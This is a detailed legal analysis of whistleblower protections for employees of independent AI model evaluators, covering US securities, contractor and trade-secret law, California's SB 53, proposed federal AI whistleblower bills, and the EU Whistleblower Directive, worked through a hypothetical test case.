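The difference decided *Moody v. American National Insurance Company* (2020) in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. Robert Moody, an independent insurance agent, had complained about alleged securities violations at a public company whose insurance he sold. He alleged that the company removed him from its advisory board, canceled its contracts with his agency and announced that the agency's office lease would end. The court dismissed the case because he was not the company's employee. For an evaluator, losing access would be much like losing those contracts.

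The issue is not completely settled. Labor Department rules count as an employee anyone whose employment a covered company "could" affect, and in 2017 a magistrate judge in Minnesota treated an independent contractor as an employee. The Texas court considered and rejected both, and its reading fits the Supreme Court's reasoning better. The EU Directive, which binds customers and business partners as well as employers, is a closer precedent for what Gitau and colleagues want.

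### How lower courts narrowed the ruling

Courts soon faced cases of the kind Sotomayor had predicted. Three months after the Supreme Court's decision, a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed a claim by Leo Gibney, who had accused his employer of planning to overbill a public company. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court held that section 806 did not apply because the public company was the victim of the alleged fraud, not the perpetrator.

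In a second Pennsylvania case, an employee of the accounting firm Grant Thornton made complaints that involved only private clients. The firm also worked for public companies, but JD Supra reports that the court did not consider this enough because that work was unrelated to her complaints.

In a 2015 case against Northwestern Mutual, a New York court limited protection to a contractor's employee who is "functionally acting as an employee of a public company" and witnesses fraud by that company in that role, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The Labor Department's review board adopted a less demanding test in 2019, in a claim by the former finance chief of a textbook seller that sold books through a public retailer and had an account with a public bank. Proskauer reports that the board rejected the claim because a contractor must "actually perform a service" for a public company,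 and the bookseller was only a customer.

These limits exclude the babysitter and most of the cleaning company's disputes. But the New York test would also exclude the staff of many evaluators, because an independent evaluator tries hard not to function as part of the developer.

### Does section 806 already protect evaluators' staff?

Section 806 applies to companies that have registered a class of securities under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act or must file reports under section 15(d). Anthropic is now covered because its shares trade on Nasdaq, which requires registration under section 12. Trading opened on November 19, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026), and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that its public offering had closed. Anthropic's earlier filings to prepare for the sale would not have been enough by themselves.

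Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been public for years. SpaceX, which also works on AI, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Section 806 does not cover a developer that is still private, as OpenAI appears to be, unless it has to file reports for another reason.

If the developer in the test case is public, the employee must next show that her organization is its contractor. That should be easy if she works for a consulting firm that the developer pays for tests. An unpaid evaluator could argue that it performs a service by testing the model and giving the developer a private report, as METR did in its exercise with four developers. The review board's test does not require payment. The developer's lawyers, or the evaluator's, could answer that the tests serve the public and that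 the developer merely permits them. The length of the work may also matter, because one limit Ginsburg mentioned was that a contractor's work should last for a significant time. Several months of reviews would be more likely to meet that limit than a weekend of tests.

The biggest obstacle is the narrow range of reports that section 806 protects. It covers reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, and breaches of federal laws on fraud against shareholders. An employee who reported that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be protected only if they reasonably believed that the developer had committed one of these violations.

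Investors are the most obvious potential victims, now that more developers have public shareholders. A hidden danger could lead to lawsuits, a recall or new regulation, so a safety summary that omits it might mislead people who relied on the summary when they bought shares. An evaluator who reported the omission would have a stronger case if the developer had made similar safety claims in its SEC filings. She could also argue that the developer was deceiving customers to sell the model, which might be wire fraud, but courts that look for a connection to shareholders might not accept this.

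She would also have to choose the right recipient. Section 806 protects reports to federal agencies, Congress and people with authority at her employer. It does not cover reports to California's Attorney General, so she would do better to go to the SEC. If the evaluator then dismissed her, she could claim reinstatement, back pay with interest and her legal costs. Under the reasoning in *Moody*, she would have no claim against the developer.

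The self-employed tester is in much the same position as Moody and could not sue the developer either. The academic would have to show that her university was the developer's contractor, which is unlikely if she arranged the access herself.

### Evaluators with federal money

The other precedent, Section 4712 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41*, can protect employees who report danger as well as fraud. It covers employees of federal contractors, subcontractors, grantees and subgrantees. An evaluator would come under it if, for example, CAISI hired it to test a model, or if it received part of a university's federal research grant. Money from private donors, a developer, a state or a foreign government would not count.

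The employee can report gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant, a gross waste of federal funds, an abuse of authority, or a violation of law related to the contract or grant. She can also report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which need not relate to any contract or grant. The law does not require that federal money pay for her own work. Read literally, it could protect everyone at an evaluator with one small grant when they report dangerous models. A court might hesitate to read a law mainly about public money so broadly.

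The employee in the test case could use this law if her organization had a federal grant. She could report that the model gave substantial help with a biological weapon without having to show that the developer had broken the law or failed to respond. She could tell Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, an official who oversees the grant, or a law enforcement agency, which would probably include California's Attorney General. The law would also protect a report to someone at her own organization who is responsible for investigating misconduct. Telling only CAISI would be risky unless CAISI managed the grant.

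The academic may benefit more than anyone. Most American research universities hold federal grants, so she probably already works for a grantee, even if the developer gave her access for an unrelated project. Her university could not lawfully punish her for reporting the danger, but the developer could still close her account.

If the evaluator retaliated, the employee would have three years to complain to the inspector general of the agency that provided the money. The inspector general normally has 180 days to report, and the head of the agency then has 30 days to decide. The agency can order reinstatement, damages and payment of legal costs. If it refuses, or takes more than 210 days without an agreed extension, the employee can sue and ask for a jury.

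This section of the U.S. Code does not protect a report about an intelligence agency's activities, or about something a person discovered while doing contract work for one. It would therefore not protect an evaluator's employee who reported a dangerous capability they found while testing a model for the National Security Agency. The section also gives no new right to disclose classified information.

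Gitau and colleagues argue that people who inspect someone else's work need protection that "travels with their work" and does not depend on who formally employs them. Section 4712 partly supports this. It addresses pressure from outside the employer by holding a contractor responsible for punishing an employee at a federal official's request, unless the official had the authority to order the punishment and left the contractor no choice. The agency can also consider disciplining the official. But a lawsuit under the section is against the contractor or grantee, and the remedies are designed for someone it employed. The law might in theory cover a developer that has its own federal contracts, but an evaluator's employee would have trouble obtaining "reinstatement" at a company she never worked for.

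### Objections to the proposal

If more people are protected, more of them could disclose a developer's trade secrets. The AWPA already allows reports to any member of Congress, and the proposal would add some protection for going public. This protection would apply if an earlier report had produced no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that the US has no precedent for letting employees go directly to the public.

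They reply that the conditions discourage premature disclosures and keep official channels as the normal route. This is only partly convincing, because their proposal would also exclude classified information but not trade secrets. Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by adopting the amendment on access without the one on public disclosure. Evaluators' staff would then have the same official channels as everyone else the bill covers.

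Developers might also worry that an evaluator expecting to lose its access for poor work could report a danger and then call the loss retaliation. Another amendment would make this easier by presuming that any forbidden action within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. If Congress also made ending access a forbidden action, a developer might have to justify every cutoff in that period.

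Sayidali and colleagues accept that a developer can fairly cut off someone who breaks its terms of service, but they worry that it may use the same terms against a researcher who finds something inconvenient. A presumption that the developer can rebut is a reasonable way to separate the two cases, since the developer has the records of why it acted. The history of section 806 is also fairly reassuring. People brought weak claims after the Supreme Court widened it, including those over the overbilling plan and the textbook seller, but courts and the Labor Department dismissed them.

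A more serious problem is that the new definitions have uncertain boundaries. An "employer" might include a cloud company that hosts an evaluator's tests or a foundation whose grant specifies what to study, because both can influence the evaluator's work through a written contract. It is also unclear what counts as "safety-relevant information", because a developer's hiring plans or computing budget can bear on safety.

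Vague terms would be especially risky alongside the proposal's criminal penalties. A manager who knowingly and willfully retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a substantial danger to the public. Gitau and colleagues expect these penalties to work mainly as a deterrent, with few prosecutions. But courts tend to resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favor. Because the same definitions would govern civil claims, that caution could narrow the protection for evaluators' staff.

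Congress could base a tighter definition on the aviation law from which the AWPA takes its complaint procedure. That law defines a contractor as a company that performs "safety-sensitive functions by contract for an air carrier". A similar definition for AI could cover organizations and individuals who test a developer's models, or check its safety claims, under a written agreement. It would include METR and the unpaid academic but exclude the cloud company and the foundation.

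## Do confidentiality agreements give way to a protected disclosure?

The employee in the test case wants to report the biological weapon test that the developer left out of its safety summary, but the developer has reminded her employer of its promise of confidentiality. In the United States, that promise would probably not stop her from telling an American official, in confidence, about a suspected violation of the law. The promise could cause her serious trouble if she reported a danger that involved no violation, wrote to a foreign regulator or spoke to a journalist. EU law overrides confidentiality agreements in more of these situations.

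### Who promised what to whom

When the evaluator hired her, the employee probably signed a confidentiality agreement (NDA) covering what she learned at work. The evaluator also promised the developer confidentiality in the access agreement. Some developers may also ask individual testers to sign an NDA with them directly.

| Promise | Who made it | Who can sue | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
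| NDA with the evaluator | The employee | The evaluator, and in some cases the developer | That she stay silent and pay for losses |
| Access agreement | The evaluator | The developer | That the evaluator return the material and pay for losses |
| Direct promise to the developer, if any | The employee | The developer | That she stay silent, return the material and pay for losses |

A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so the developer ordinarily can't sue an employee of the evaluator for breaking an access agreement that only her employer signed. But it can sue the evaluator, which is usually responsible for what its staff do with the material, and this gives the evaluator its own reason to keep her quiet.

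The developer might also try to enforce her NDA with the evaluator. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court allowed outsiders to enforce a contract only if benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the parties. A developer would find it easier to enforce an NDA that specifically mentions developers' information than a general one.

If she reported in confidence, the developer could struggle to prove a loss, because its competitors would have learned nothing. But she would still have to pay a lawyer, and a broad court order could stop her from answering an investigator's follow-up questions.

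A developer can sue over a trade secret even without a contract. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Details of how a developer trains its models could easily qualify. An embarrassing test result is a less obvious trade secret, though the developer could argue that competitors would learn something about the model from it.

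### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024, news reports revealed that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticize the company, and to keep that promise secret, to be sure of keeping equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo was one of those who refused to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. The company told former employees it would not take their equity away and released most of them from the promise, without any court having ruled on the agreements.

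The open letter that Kokotajlo and 12 others published that June was called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Sayidali and colleagues quote its complaint that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity;
- to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise;
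- to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protected trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

In the second request, outside experts receive warnings. An evaluator's employee may also need to give one, but the letter asked for these commitments only for companies' current and former employees.

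In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged people from reporting to federal authorities. OpenAI later published its internal policy on raising concerns. In SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, California legislated against contracts that silence whistleblowers. These changes mostly concern contracts between a developer and its own staff. Developers and evaluators still negotiate access agreements privately, and the developer usually has more leverage because it can refuse access.

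### Why an unenforceable agreement can still work

A person who wrongly believes that an NDA binds her may never learn that it doesn't. The best official account of this problem is *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

Between June 2024 and March 2026, GAO reviewed documents and interviewed officials at four agencies: the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Internal Revenue Service and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints at the Labor Department. It also interviewed six organizations with direct experience of whistleblowing, including Whistleblower Aid and the Society for Corporate Compliance and Ethics. Specialists at most of the six said that NDAs discourage reports if they are too restrictive or do not specify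 which reports they allow. They explained that courts will probably refuse to enforce very broad NDAs, but that the people who signed them may not understand this. Two specialists said that the cost of legal advice also deters people from reporting.

Sayidali and colleagues cite the GAO study as finding that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when they are unenforceable. That is a fair summary of what the specialists said, but GAO chose the agencies and organizations by judgment, did not survey workers and did not estimate how many people stay silent. Several of the organizations exist to help whistleblowers, so they are more likely to meet people with bad experiences.

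The FTC's experience is stronger evidence. Its officials told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate with an investigation, or had limited what they said, because of an NDA. Some NDAs required people to tell the company under investigation about any contact with law enforcement, which meant the company could prepare its answers before the FTC asked questions. A similar clause in an access agreement would require an evaluator to warn the developer before going to a regulator.

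According to GAO, the FTC's competition staff took the position in 2023 that contract terms that impede their investigations "are contrary to public policy and therefore unenforceable". This helps evaluators more than a rule about employment contracts would, because the staff also had customers and suppliers in mind. In 2024 the FTC said something similar about franchise owners, who depend on a larger company for their business. But the FTC cannot protect anyone from retaliation, and the SEC was the only one of the four agencies that reported taking direct action against restrictive NDAs.

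### Rights that a contract cannot waive

Under the AWPA's non-waiver provision, section 3(c) of the U.S. Senate bill, no "contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment" could waive or alter the rights and remedies that the bill creates.

Suppose the evaluator dismissed the employee for going to California's Attorney General, and she sued. The evaluator could not use her NDA as a defense, because she could not have signed away her right to be free from retaliation. If the evaluator sued her for breaking the NDA, she could argue that the lawsuit was further retaliation. That argument should succeed even if she had already left, because the bill covers the conditions of "post-employment" as well as employment.

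Gitau and colleagues read section 3(c) as preventing an employer from enforcing an NDA against someone who has made a protected disclosure. This is probably right when the employer is the evaluator, but the developer's position is different because the bill gives a staff member rights only against an organization that pays her. If she had signed a promise of confidentiality to the developer and it sued her, the court would not be waiving her rights under the bill by enforcing that promise, because she has none against the developer.

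She could reply that Congress would be unlikely to protect a report and then let another company collect damages from her for making it. Courts can refuse to enforce a contract if public policy clearly outweighs the reasons for enforcing it, and a federal law encouraging these reports would be good evidence of that policy. In *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2017), a federal court in San Diego let an internal auditor use a public policy defense against his former employer, a bank that had sued him over confidential information he gave to regulators. Her argument is reasonable, but a judge would have to weigh the interests in her case, so she could not be sure of the result when she decided whether to report.

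The remarks of the bill's sponsor, Senator Grassley, don't settle the question. According to a transcript from his office, he called some NDAs "a way of covering up things that are wrong", but he also said his legislation "isn't about upending any non-disclosure agreements". A developer's lawyers could quote the second remark, but it would probably carry little weight because he made it in an interview and the bill's text matters more.

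California already has a defense that may be more useful against a developer. Section 47 of its Civil Code creates a privilege for statements people make to officials to prompt action. In *McNair v. City and County of San Francisco* (2016), the California Court of Appeal applied this privilege to a driver's claim for breach of contract after a city doctor told the Department of Motor Vehicles about the driver's medical condition. The doctor's disclosure resembles an evaluator's report in one important way, because it revealed private information to warn an agency about a danger to the public.

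The privilege does not defeat every contract claim. In *Wentland v. Wass* (2005), the same court declined to apply it to a man accused of repeating, in a court filing, allegations he had agreed not to make. Judges ask whether protecting the statement would serve the privilege's purpose. A warning about a biological weapon is a strong case for protection, but the developer might have chosen another state's law in the access agreement. If California's law applied, she could also ask the court to strike the lawsuit early and make the developer pay her legal fees.

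### Immunity for the disclosure itself

Federal trade secret law uses a second technique, immunity, which removes liability for certain disclosures no matter who sues. Senators Leahy and Grassley proposed this immunity in an amendment, and it became part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016.

Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code protects an individual from liability under federal or state trade secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. She can also disclose the secret in a court document filed under seal, including in a retaliation lawsuit against her employer.

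The immunity covers "an individual", whether or not that person works for the owner of the secret. It would therefore defeat a developer's trade secret claim against an evaluator's employee who reported the omitted test to California's Attorney General. She could also take the result to a lawyer and ask the lawyer to contact the authorities, because the section covers indirect disclosures.

The developer could instead sue her for breach of contract. Section 1833(b) removes liability under "trade secret law", and a contract claim does not obviously fall under that law. A court might refuse to let the developer get around the immunity this way, but the section does not expressly require it to.

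She would also lose the immunity if she did not suspect a violation of the law. The AWPA would protect a report about a failure to respond to a danger, whether or not anyone had broken the law, but it would not extend the trade secret immunity to such reports. Congress could easily fix this by adding them to section 1833(b). The section also protects individuals, which is a problem for an evaluation organization that might want to make the report in its own name.

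Section 1833(b) requires employers to mention the immunity in any contract with an employee that covers confidential information, or to refer there to a policy document that explains how to report violations. "Employee" here includes contractors and consultants, so a developer must notify a self-employed tester it hires. An employer that fails to give notice can't recover punitive damages or its legal fees if it later sues that person under the act. An evaluator's employee must get the notice from the evaluator, not the developer, and a sentence in the evaluator's standard contract would be enough.

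The European Union's Whistleblower Directive provides much wider immunity. Under Article 21, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 21 Measures for protection against retaliation*, people who report under the Directive do not break "any restriction on disclosure of information" and incur no liability "of any kind" for the report. This applies only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

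This wording covers claims for breach of contract as well as trade secret claims, whether her employer or the developer brings them. The wording is also consistent with the EU's separate directive on trade secrets, which, according to the text on EU Monitor, makes disclosing a trade secret lawful if EU or national law allows it. Under Article 24 of the Whistleblower Directive, she could not agree in advance to give up the immunity.

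The requirement that a disclosure be necessary is a sensible safeguard for developers. The employee in Berlin could send a regulator the omitted result and enough context to understand it, but she would have trouble justifying sending a folder of unrelated training data.

Article 21 may protect the evaluator too. In court proceedings, it shields the people and organizations listed in Article 4, which include an organization that the whistleblower works for. If the developer sued the evaluator because one of the evaluator's employees had reported a breach, the evaluator could argue that it was immune too. The developer might try to avoid Article 21 by suing in California under an access agreement governed by California law, since a court there would not have to treat the Directive as a defense.

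### Making the silencing contract unlawful

Non-waiver and immunity are most useful to people who have already spoken and need a defense. Sayidali and colleagues complain that the federal AI bills do nothing for a researcher who is still deciding whether to speak. Securities law addresses this problem with a third technique, which is to ban contracts that silence people.

Under the SEC's Rule 21F-17 (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*), no one may impede an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. The rule prohibits enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication, except for certain agreements about lawyers' confidential work for their clients.

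A company can break the rule even if its agreements keep no one from reporting. In the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the agency penalized a shoe retailer over separation agreements that about 148 departing employees had signed to receive severance pay. The agreements allowed them to report to the SEC but made them give up any financial reward for doing so. Foot Locker had to pay $148,000, although the SEC knew of no case in which the company had enforced the clause or anyone had decided not to report because of it. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) points out that this comes to $1,000 for each agreement. A penalty at that rate would mean very little to a large AI developer.

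The rule also applies to contracts with people who are not employees. The National Law Review describes a settlement with a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that had impeded reporting by their clients. The largest penalty so far, $18 million, was against J.P. Morgan Securities in 2024 over agreements with its clients.

An access agreement could therefore break Rule 21F-17 today. If it forbade an evaluator's staff from disclosing anything without the developer's consent, it would on its face stop them from telling the SEC that the developer had misled investors. The rule would apply even if the developer did not employ them and its shares were not publicly traded. This is probably the strongest existing American rule against silencing evaluators, but it covers only reports to the SEC about securities law. It would not protect an employee who told California's Attorney General about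 a danger to public health.

It also depends on the SEC's willingness to act, which has varied:

- The SEC brought 32 actions over efforts to impede whistleblowers between 2011 and November 2024, according to GAO.
- Eleven of them were in the 2024 fiscal year, a record and twice as many as in the year before, as Arnold & Porter (2024) noted.
- Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) found whistleblower rule violations "notably absent" from the following year's results.
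- The Foot Locker settlement in May 2026 was the first of its kind since January 2025, according to Debevoise.

The second of Debevoise's dates falls within the 2025 fiscal year, so the SEC seems to have settled at least one case that year, before the change of administration. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) covers rewards and tips in detail but mentions no action against anyone for impeding whistleblowers. Debevoise expects the current SEC to bring fewer such cases and to focus on wording that its staff consider clearly unlawful.

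Some lawyers doubt that the SEC had the power to adopt such a broad rule. Allen Matkins' *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority* discusses these doubts but also cites a New York federal court decision rejecting a challenge. Congress would avoid this dispute by writing a similar ban into the AWPA.

SB 53 contains such a ban for AI, and FindLaw lists it among California's current laws. According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), section 1107.1(a) forbids frontier developers from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's transparency rules. Section 1107.1(b) forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures protected by section 1102.5.

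The ban applies to contracts that a frontier developer enters into, which include access agreements. But it protects only covered employees, and an access agreement restricts the evaluator's staff, who are probably not covered. The same clause could therefore be illegal in the contracts of a developer's own engineers and lawful in an access agreement. The provision that legislators dropped from the bill in 2025 would have closed this gap.

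Section 1102.5 separately forbids California employers from having policies that prevent employees from reporting suspected violations to the government, and this applies to the evaluator's own NDA. But the section makes an exception for rules that protect trade secrets and for action against employees who disclose them. An evaluator that dismissed its employee might argue that section 1102.5 did not protect her because the omitted test result was the developer's trade secret.

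That argument should be weak in the test case. A large developer may redact trade secrets from the summary that SB 53 requires, but it must describe what it redacted and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. A developer that omitted a test without saying so would find it awkward to claim later that the omission protected a trade secret. The federal immunity in section 1833(b) also suggests that trade secret law is not meant to prevent confidential reports to officials. But section 1833(b) limits liability for the disclosure and does not forbid an employer to dismiss the person who made it, so the exception in section 1102.5 remains a risk.

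Gitau and colleagues want the AWPA to bar employers from impeding or discouraging protected reports. Their draft would cover any confidentiality agreement that someone "could reasonably" understand as restricting such reports, so nobody would have to prove that a particular person had stayed silent. Because they also define "employer" more broadly, the ban would probably apply to access agreements.

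Developers could comply by adding a sentence saying that nothing in the agreement limits reports to the authorities. This would be little burden for developers with nothing to hide, and it would address any objection that they can't predict how an anxious reader will understand a contract. OSHA already offers similar wording in its template for settling retaliation complaints, and GAO says OSHA will not close a case if the settlement restricts such reports.

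### Can she take the documents?

An employee who is allowed to report what she knows is not always allowed to copy the evidence. Section 1833(b) does not excuse "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". The AWPA would protect only a "lawful act", and an employer could argue that copying files against its rules was unlawful. A court should not accept that every breach of an NDA makes a report unlawful, since the non-waiver rule would then achieve very little, but copying large numbers of files is harder to defend.

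In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Mary Cafasso, an employee who suspected fraud against the government, had broken her confidentiality agreement by copying almost 11 gigabytes of her employer's data. The court did not decide whether public policy might excuse an employee who took documents to expose fraud. It said that such an employee would have to show why she reasonably needed them, which Cafasso could not do because she had taken far too much.

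Giving documents only to a lawyer is safer but does not guarantee that a court will dismiss a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed documents and given them to his attorney. The employee claimed immunity under section 1833(b), but a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it did not yet know what the documents contained or whether he would use them only to report a violation.

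Computer crime law poses a limited threat to an evaluator's employee. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a person does not break the main federal computer crime law by misusing information she was entitled to open. She could break it by opening files that were off limits to her. Because a tester's job may include finding out whether a model can break into protected systems, the access agreement should state clearly what testers are allowed to access.

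The EU Directive protects whistleblowers more broadly. A whistleblower is not liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right. According to the recitals, this protects people who copy documents they can lawfully open, or take them off the premises, even if a contract forbids it. Hacking is one example in the recitals of a crime that the Directive does not excuse.

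The employee in the test case may not need to take any documents. She could write down the name and date of the test, what the model did and where the developer keeps the record, then let an authority demand the record. That carries less legal risk than taking it herself, although the developer might alter or delete it before the authority obtains a copy.

### The test case, one recipient at a time

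She probably broke neither her NDA nor the access agreement when she told her supervisor about the omitted test, because the information stayed inside the evaluator. But if the access agreement limited the material to named staff and he was not one of them, the developer could accuse the evaluator of a breach. Section 1833(b) would not help, because a supervisor is neither an official nor an attorney. Evaluators should therefore make sure that such agreements always name somebody senior.

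If an evaluator's employee tells California's Attorney General that a developer has broken SB 53, most of the rules favor her. Section 1833(b) defeats a trade secret claim against her, and section 1102.5 restrains her employer, though that section has an exception for trade secrets. The developer has no contract claim against her unless she signed a promise to it or her NDA was meant to benefit it, and section 47 gives her a defense in either case. The evaluator is more exposed because it certainly promised confidentiality and section 1833(b) does not mention organizations. It could rely on section 47 or on public policy, but a small nonprofit might settle rather than test those defenses in court against one of the world's richest companies.

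She has less protection if she can report only a danger, because the federal immunity and section 1102.5 both require a suspected violation of the law. The Civil Code's privilege could still apply, since the doctor in *McNair* was reporting a risk and not a crime. She would be wise to ask a lawyer whether the omission broke a law before she writes the report, and section 1833(b) lets her show the lawyer the result for that purpose.

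A report to the EU's AI Office is much better protected in Berlin than in California. In Berlin, Article 21 protects her from claims under any of the contracts, if German law gives it proper effect. In California, section 1833(b) does not cover the report because an EU official is not a "Federal, State, or local government official", and Rule 21F-17 covers only reports to the SEC. She could argue that public policy should protect a warning to a foreign regulator about a biological weapon, but she would have little American law to cite. Telling the AI Office only that the developer's series of tests is incomplete would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the existence of a test can also be confidential.

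Speaking to a journalist would be the riskiest choice in California. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors lost their jobs after telling a newspaper about problems with the company's accounting controls. They argued that a news story might eventually lead regulators to act, but a federal appeals court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected only reports to the recipients it listed, which did not include the press. Section 1833(b) does not cover disclosures to journalists either, and neither the AWPA nor SB 53 names journalists as recipients. The developer could also show real losses much more easily after a news story than after a confidential report.

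California's Silenced No More Act is unlikely to give her an exception. GAO says it restricts non-disparagement agreements that would stop departing employees from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment. The developer was responsible for the misleading safety summary, and the developer's offices are not her workplace.

In Berlin, the immunity in Article 21 also covers public disclosures. She would have to meet the Directive's conditions for going public and reasonably believe that the details she published were necessary to reveal the breach. Publishing that the developer had hidden a dangerous result might pass that test, but publishing the model's instructions for making a weapon almost certainly would not, and could help someone make one.

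The self-employed tester signed her NDA directly with the developer, so it can sue her more easily than it can sue the evaluator's employee. The AWPA would also help her more, because the developer pays her and section 3(c) would stop it from using the NDA to defeat her rights. The developer can sue the unpaid academic just as easily, but section 3(c) would not help her, because the developer owes her no employer's duty. She would depend on section 1833(b), Rule 21F-17 and the Civil Code's privilege, none of which requires her to have been paid. Official secrecy rules may also bind a government evaluator's employee, and exceptions in a private contract do not relax those rules.

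## How far staff of government evaluators are protected

American whistleblower law protects government evaluators better than private ones in some ways and worse in others. A tester at CAISI is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law, whereas section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects a nonprofit's tester only if she suspects a violation. But federal employees can commit a crime by leaking a company's confidential information, and the law that makes this a crime may also remove their whistleblower protection. Britain applies one statute to both groups, but it protects civil servants less than private employees when their work involves national security.

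### What CAISI's staff can report

The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids federal agencies to take a "personnel action", such as a dismissal, a transfer or a poor appraisal, against an employee because of a protected report. Under section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, she must reasonably believe that her information is evidence of one of the following:

- a violation of any law, rule or regulation;
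- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

An employee of a government evaluator can report to the Office of Special Counsel (a federal agency that investigates retaliation), an inspector general (who investigates misconduct in a department), or Congress. The Whistleblower Protection Act can also protect a disclosure to anyone else, including a newspaper, which is more than SB 53 or the AWPA expressly offers. But this wider protection does not apply if the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law" or if an executive order requires secrecy for defense or foreign affairs.

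The Act mainly addresses wrongdoing by the government, so evaluators who report a developer may find it harder to get protection. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, held in *Covington v. Department of the Interior* (2023) that a report of wrongdoing by an outside body qualifies only if the wrongdoing implicates the government's "interests and good name". A CAISI tester who reported a developer would have to show that connection. She could probably do so if the public took CAISI's testing as a sign that the model was safe, but she would have more trouble if CAISI had never mentioned the model.

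The Act also does not cover posts that the government has excepted from its normal hiring rules because of their confidential or policy-making character. The Trump administration has tried to put some career staff in such a category. Someone who runs experiments is unlikely to be put there, but an official who decides what CAISI publishes about those experiments might be.

An employee who faces retaliation complains to the Office of Special Counsel. If it closes her case or fails to act within 120 days, she can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The burden of proof shifts to the agency much as it shifts to the developer under SB 53, and the board can order reinstatement, back pay and compensation. She normally has no right to a jury trial, which the AWPA would give a private-sector employee.

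The people who run this system are also vulnerable to dismissal. In early 2025, President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and more than a dozen inspectors general. For several months that year, the board had too few members to decide appeals.

### Robert MacLean and the meaning of "law"

In July 2003, the Transportation Security Administration warned its air marshals about a possible plot to hijack airliners. Within days it canceled their overnight missions from Las Vegas, and a supervisor told one of them, Robert MacLean, that the aim was to save money on hotels. MacLean thought the cancellation was dangerous and illegal. After the supervisor and an inspector general's office did nothing, he told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed its decision. In 2006, after learning that he was the source, it fired him for violating its regulations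 against disclosing "sensitive security information".

The Supreme Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Chief Justice John Roberts noted that Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same section but only "law" in the exception, so a regulation could not remove an employee's protection. The Court also held that the statute behind the regulation did not itself prohibit the disclosure, because it only told the agency to write rules against disclosures the agency judged harmful to transport security. Justices Sotomayor and Kennedy agreed about regulations but thought that this statute did prohibit the disclosure.

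CAISI therefore can't take away its staff's protection by adopting a confidentiality rule or promising a developer secrecy in an access agreement. MacLean's case is less encouraging about speed, since he won almost nine years after he lost his job.

### Does the Trade Secrets Act silence a tester?

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) is a statute that directly prohibits disclosures. A federal employee commits a crime if she reveals, without legal authority, what she learned at work about a company's trade secrets, processes or operations. She can go to prison for up to a year and must lose her job. A developer's unpublished test results could easily be covered, even if they are not trade secrets in the ordinary sense.

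Whether the act "specifically" prohibits such a disclosure is not settled. The act's breadth helps the tester. In *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington found the Trade Secrets Act too sweeping to qualify under a freedom of information rule that covers material a statute "specifically" exempts from release. The Senate committee that explained the whistleblower exception in 1978 used much the same language as that rule. But the act is aimed at federal employees and names the kinds of information they must protect, which is more than the statute in MacLean's case did. A court could go either way, so a careful lawyer would tell her to assume that the exception applies.

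The way CAISI arranges its tests could weaken a tester's protection. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, often works with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. Under section 3710a of title 15, no trade secrets or confidential commercial information obtained from a company under such an agreement "shall be disclosed". A tester who saw a developer's data under one of these agreements would find it much harder to argue that no law specifically prohibited her from revealing it.

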